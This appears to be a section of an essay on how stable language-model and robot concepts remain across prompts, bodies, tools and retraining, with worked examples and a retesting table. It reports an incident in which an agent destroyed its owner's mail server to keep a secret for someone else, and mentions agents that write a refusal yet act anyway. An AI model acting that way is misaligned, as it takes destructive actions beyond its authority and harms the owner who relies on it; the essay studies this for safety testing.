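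The psychologist Steven Pinker had earlier dismissed such effects of language as biases in a vague task, not signs of differently structured minds. Athanasopoulos and colleagues reply that this assumes a fixed structure beneath the biases. It does, but their experiment doesn't rule out such a structure. The English speakers presumably still knew how long a minute was and could read a clock, just as people wearing a ski glove still knew what "good" meant.

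### How much a language model's concepts vary

*Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* (Suresh, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2023) was the first direct comparison of people and language models on this point, and it found that the models were less consistent across tasks than people. It measured how similar 30 things (15 tools and 15 reptiles and amphibians) are to one another using three tasks: listing features, choosing which of two things is more like a third, and rating pairs from 1 to 7. For people, distances between the things in one task accounted for 72% to 96% of the variation in another, even though some participants were Belgian students answering in Dutch and others were Americans answering in English.

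GPT-3's answers were less consistent across tasks. Its feature lists and choices between two things matched at 72%, but its ratings of pairs accounted for less than half the variation in either. Suresh and colleagues suggested that the model might have no coherent core of concepts behind its answers.

That conclusion was stronger than the evidence supported. Most of the disagreement came from the ratings, so GPT-3 may have been bad at using a seven-point scale. The human figures were also group averages, which hide individual inconsistency. GPT-3 is now many generations old.

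Later measurements found more stability, though mostly under milder changes of context. Xu and colleagues had LLaMA3-70B supply words for descriptions, varied the examples in the prompt, and compared how the model arranged the concepts each time. The arrangement after one example had a correlation of 0.80 with the arrangement after 120. After 24 examples, the correlation was 0.97. Part of the early difference probably arose because the model had not yet worked out the task, since its answers also improved over the same range.

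Xu and colleagues also gave the model a false example that paired a description with a meaningless symbol. When that was the only example, the model copied the symbol. As they added correct examples for *other* concepts, the model gave the right word more often. A misleading context can therefore change how a model uses a concept without erasing what it has learned about it.

Hu, Niu and Varma (2026), in *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, studied how a change of prompt moves a concept. They gave 23 models about 1,000 words in a neutral prompt, and then in prompts about categories, perception, typical situations, feelings or general knowledge. The displacement of a word *w* is

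φ(w) = r(w, new prompt) − r(w, neutral prompt)

where r is the model's internal state for the word. If a prompt moved every word by the same amount in the same direction, the distances between words would stay the same. But the most common direction accounted for only 7% to 15% of the variation. Concrete words tended to move in more uniform directions than abstract ones, and words with many close neighbours in meaning tended to move less.

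The movements were similar enough across models that Hu and colleagues could use the pattern in one to predict, better than chance, how words would move in another. They conclude that concepts are stable in their relations to one another and flexible in how context moves them. Their evidence is better for the flexibility than for the stability, because they mostly compared different models given the same prompt. This shows that context has similar effects across models, but not how much of a concept's relations survive those effects within one model. The correlations Xu and colleagues measured bear more directly on that question.

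There is also some evidence that models reuse a core set of features to compute a concept from one prompt to the next. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) traced the internal features that contributed to concepts such as toxicity and sentiment across 100 prompts. The full set varied, but the features that best predicted the concept appeared 6 to 21 times as often as a random feature. Some of this difference is expected, because a feature that rarely appeared would be a poor predictor.

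By contrast, *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding* (2026) found serious conceptual inconsistency in leading models, whose knowledge did not seem to follow the same orderly hierarchy as people's. The models became more consistent and agreed more with human judgements only when a separate procedure forced their answers to fit a hierarchy.

A model's answers can be inconsistent when it switches from producing something to checking it. Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, tested this with 491 concepts and ten models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. For example, a model would list something's attributes and then be asked whether the thing had them. In one case, Gemini 2.5 described a line on a football pitch as clearly marked and strategically important, then said that the description did not fit.

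Average agreement, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.89 when models had to give a valid example of a concept, 0.60 when they had to list several, and −0.08 when they had to write a correct answer with an incomplete explanation and then judge it. The weights were the same in both steps, so the difference came from the task and the wording.

In a comparison based on medical mistakes that doctors had confirmed, the more consistent models also repeated more of the mistakes, even after Mancoridis and Hitzig controlled for the models' scores on medical exam questions. This may be because a model that approves almost anything will also approve its own work. Mancoridis and Hitzig acknowledge that they haven't fully separated this tendency from consistent use of a concept.

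### Comparing bodies with contexts

Researchers who study embodiment in people have recognised that both bodies and contexts affect the results. Ibáñez, Kühne and colleagues (2023), in *Ecological Meanings*, list individual differences and context as two sources of variation in how people understand language. Comparing the size of the two gives a test for a change of body. The change matters to a concept only if it makes more difference than ordinary changes of context make in the same body:

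R = D_body / D_context

D_body is the average difference between two bodies in the same context, and D_context is the average difference between contexts in the same body. The change of body passes the test if R is greater than 1.

Suppose an engineer shows the robot 100 pictures in a kitchen, a workshop and an office, and asks two questions about each. The engineer then fits the suction pad, gives the robot time to learn, and repeats the test. The invented numbers below show how many of the 100 answers differ.

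| Question | Between rooms, with the gripper | Average | Between hands, in each room | Average | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is this a handle? | 12, 18, 15 | 15 | 10, 12, 8 | 10 | 0.67 |
| Could you pick this up? | 9, 11, 10 | 10 | 38, 42, 40 | 40 | 4.0 |

The new hand changed the robot's answers about handles less than walking into the workshop does. But the hand changed its answers about what it can pick up four times as much as moving between rooms does.

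The engineer should also ask the same questions twice in the same room. When Mancoridis and Hitzig repeated 200 of their tests five times each, about 92% of the verdicts matched the majority for that test. If a robot changed 8 answers in 100 when nothing else had changed, a difference of 10 answers in 100 between two hands would be little evidence that the hand mattered.

The result depends on which contexts the engineer chooses. In the experiments with good and bad animals, an unstable plank shifted people's choices by 47 percentage points, while right-handers and left-handers differed by only 19. By this test, lifelong handedness would matter less than a change of context, but only because the unstable plank counts as an ordinary context. An engineer could make a new hand look harmless by including a sufficiently unusual room in the comparison. The fairest contexts are probably those in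 which the system already operates.

Averages can also hide a small, consistent change. Suppose the ten or so pictures on which the two hands disagree always show the same thin wire handles, which the robot no longer counts as handles. The changes between rooms reverse when the robot goes back to the kitchen, but this one doesn't. R would still be 0.67, even though the robot's concept had become narrower. So a low R shows that a change is no larger than usual, but the engineer still has to check which answers changed.

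Existing results allow a rough version of the test for a new sensor. The correlations of 0.95 to 0.99 between language models with and without vision training are about the same as the 0.97 that Xu and colleagues found between prompts with 24 and 120 examples. This comparison is only suggestive because the models, words and measures differed, but it gives no sign that learning from pictures changed the concepts more than an ordinary change of prompt does.

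Losing a sense can also have little measurable effect. Ibáñez and colleagues report that people who had lost their sense of smell were as fast and accurate as others at judging words such as "incense".

### The same model with tools

Engineers can change what a language model is able to do without changing its weights. They describe the available tools in the prompt, such as one that deletes a file. When the model writes a request in the right form, a separate program carries it out and adds the result to the text. The model then continues from there.

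If the engineer connects the program but leaves out the description, the model could delete files, but nothing in its context would lead it to try. If the engineer includes the description but not the program, the model outputs a request to delete a file and nothing happens, much as the NARS robot kept trying to pull with a suction pad. Adding the description changes the model's representations at once, because the description is part of the context, but what the model learned about deleting files during training stays in its weights.

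The same flaw in a concept can matter much more once the model can act. Suppose a model wrongly classes one needed file in a hundred as "obsolete". As a chatbot, it gives its owner a list of files to delete, and the owner may notice the mistakes. As an agent working through 300 needed files by itself, it would delete about three of them.

In a more drastic case, described in *Agents of Chaos* (2026), an agent destroyed its own mail server to keep a secret for someone other than its owner. It could have asked that person to change their password instead, and it did not consider that its owner would lose the use of the server too. The paper compares this to the frame problem in early AI, the difficulty of specifying everything that an action changes and everything it leaves unchanged.

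The incident doesn't show that the agent's concept of a mail server differed from the one the same model has in a chat. If someone had asked the model what happens when you delete a mail server, it might well have said that nobody can use it any more. In that case, the agent had the knowledge but failed to apply it, as some language models did with categories of animals. Researchers could distinguish a different concept from a failure to apply the same one by asking the model the question in a chat and then giving it the task in a disposable copy of the system.

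Many agents also differ from chatbots in their weights. Developers can train a model further on tasks that need tools, adjusting its weights to make successful sequences of actions more likely. This changes what the model has stored, whereas a prompt only changes which parts of it are used. Narrow training could also damage unrelated knowledge, as it did in some robot controllers. So a comparison between a company's chatbot and its agent may mix the effects of tools, instructions and training. To separate them, an experimenter would have to test both the original and the retrained weights, each with and without tools.

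Safety behaviour also needs to be compared across settings, because refusing takes a different form in each. A chatbot refuses by writing that it won't help. An agent has to refuse by not taking the action, since it could write a refusal and then act anyway. A robot controller that outputs only movements can refuse only by staying still or moving away.

None of the studies above tested one model on the same requests in all three roles of chatbot, agent and robot controller, so they don't establish whether refusals carry over from one role to another. Mancoridis and Hitzig found large differences even between two text-only tasks, which is a good reason not to assume that they do. A model's refusals in a chat are stronger evidence of how it classifies requests than of what it will do with tools.

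### When a goal has to be translated

How a system interprets an instruction such as "don't delete anything important" depends on its concepts. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) examines what happens to an agent's goal when its ontology, meaning its model of what exists and how those things behave, changes. Suppose an agent must keep a room at a certain temperature, and its goal defines temperature by the movement of atoms. If the agent then adopts quantum physics, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects, the goal is no longer fully defined, a problem de Blanc calls an ontological crisis.

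The proposed solution is a translation, φ, from states in the new model to states in the old one. Because the match may be uncertain, φ gives probabilities. If U₀ is the old measure of how good each state is, the new one is

U₁(s) = Σ φ(t | s) · U₀(t)

where *s* is a state in the new model and the sum covers every state *t* in the old one. To find φ, de Blanc's program looks for translations in both directions that make the two models' predictions match. After translating a state, predicting the result of an action and translating back, the agent should get nearly the same answer as it would from predicting directly. The two models should also agree about what the agent will observe.

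De Blanc tried this on an agent in a corridor. The agent can move left or right and can detect only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its initial model of the corridor has four places, and its goal is to stand at the right end. It then learns that there are five places. The table gives the best translation the program found, and the last column applies the same translation to a different goal.

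| Place in the new model | Matching place in the old model | Value if the goal was "right end" | Value if the goal was "third from the left" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally likely | 0 | 0.496 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The original goal translates perfectly, but an agent that had wanted the third place from the left would now go to the fourth. In the old corridor, the third place from the left was also the place next to the right end. In the longer corridor these are different places, and the translation keeps the goal of being next to the right end. A programmer who had meant the third place from the left would get the wrong result, and no one could tell from the two models which description the programmer had in mind.

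Changing a robot's hand can likewise make two descriptions that applied to nearly the same things apply to different ones. While the robot had a gripper, "handle" and "part I can hold" might have applied to nearly the same things in the kitchen. With a suction pad, the parts it can hold are mostly flat panels. If someone had told the robot to keep handles clear, and it had learned to take the word to mean the parts it can hold, it might now keep the cupboard fronts clear and stack boxes against the handles.

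De Blanc's method doesn't cover this case, because it assumes that the agent's sensors and motors stay the same. De Blanc leaves their replacement as a problem for others. The method compares the two models' predictions for each action, but "close the fingers" has no obvious counterpart among the actions of a suction pad. Someone would have to supply one, just as the researchers who matched human and robot hands had to decide which finger was the thumb. New sensors raise a similar difficulty, because the corridor agent's observations identify the two ends.

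Defining an agent's goal in terms of its inputs might avoid the need for translation, since the inputs stay the same when only the agent's model of the world changes. De Blanc objects that the people who build an agent care about the world, and that the agent may find ways to manipulate a signal that only stands for it. A goal defined by what a camera records also has no clear meaning once a different sensor replaces the camera.

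Adding a tool leaves the model's stored knowledge of the world unchanged, so it does not by itself cause an ontological crisis in de Blanc's sense. The instruction now applies to actions that the model could previously only describe. Training the model as an agent or a robot controller is more likely to cause such a crisis, because it can change the concepts the model uses to interpret the instruction. Language models usually have no separate list of states and values for an engineer to translate, so the engineer has to infer from their behaviour whether a goal has survived.

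### What to retest after a move

The most useful tests depend on what the engineer changed:

| Change | What to retest first |
|---|---|
| Host hardware | Borderline cases, where rounding or faulty components could change the answer |
| Sensor | Recognition of everything that the instructions mention |
| Effector | Beliefs about what the system can hold, move or open, and any rules that rely on them |
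| Tools or instructions | Whether the system holds back from forbidden actions, as well as what it writes about them |
| Weights, through further training | All of the above, and knowledge that has nothing to do with the new task |

For most concepts, the engineer can repeat a fixed set of questions and tasks in several familiar settings before the move, then compare any change after the move with the variation among those settings. Rules against serious harm need a stricter standard. If a system never deleted its owner's mail before the move but does so once in a hundred trials afterwards, the engineer should investigate, even if its use of the word "delete" varies more than that between prompts.
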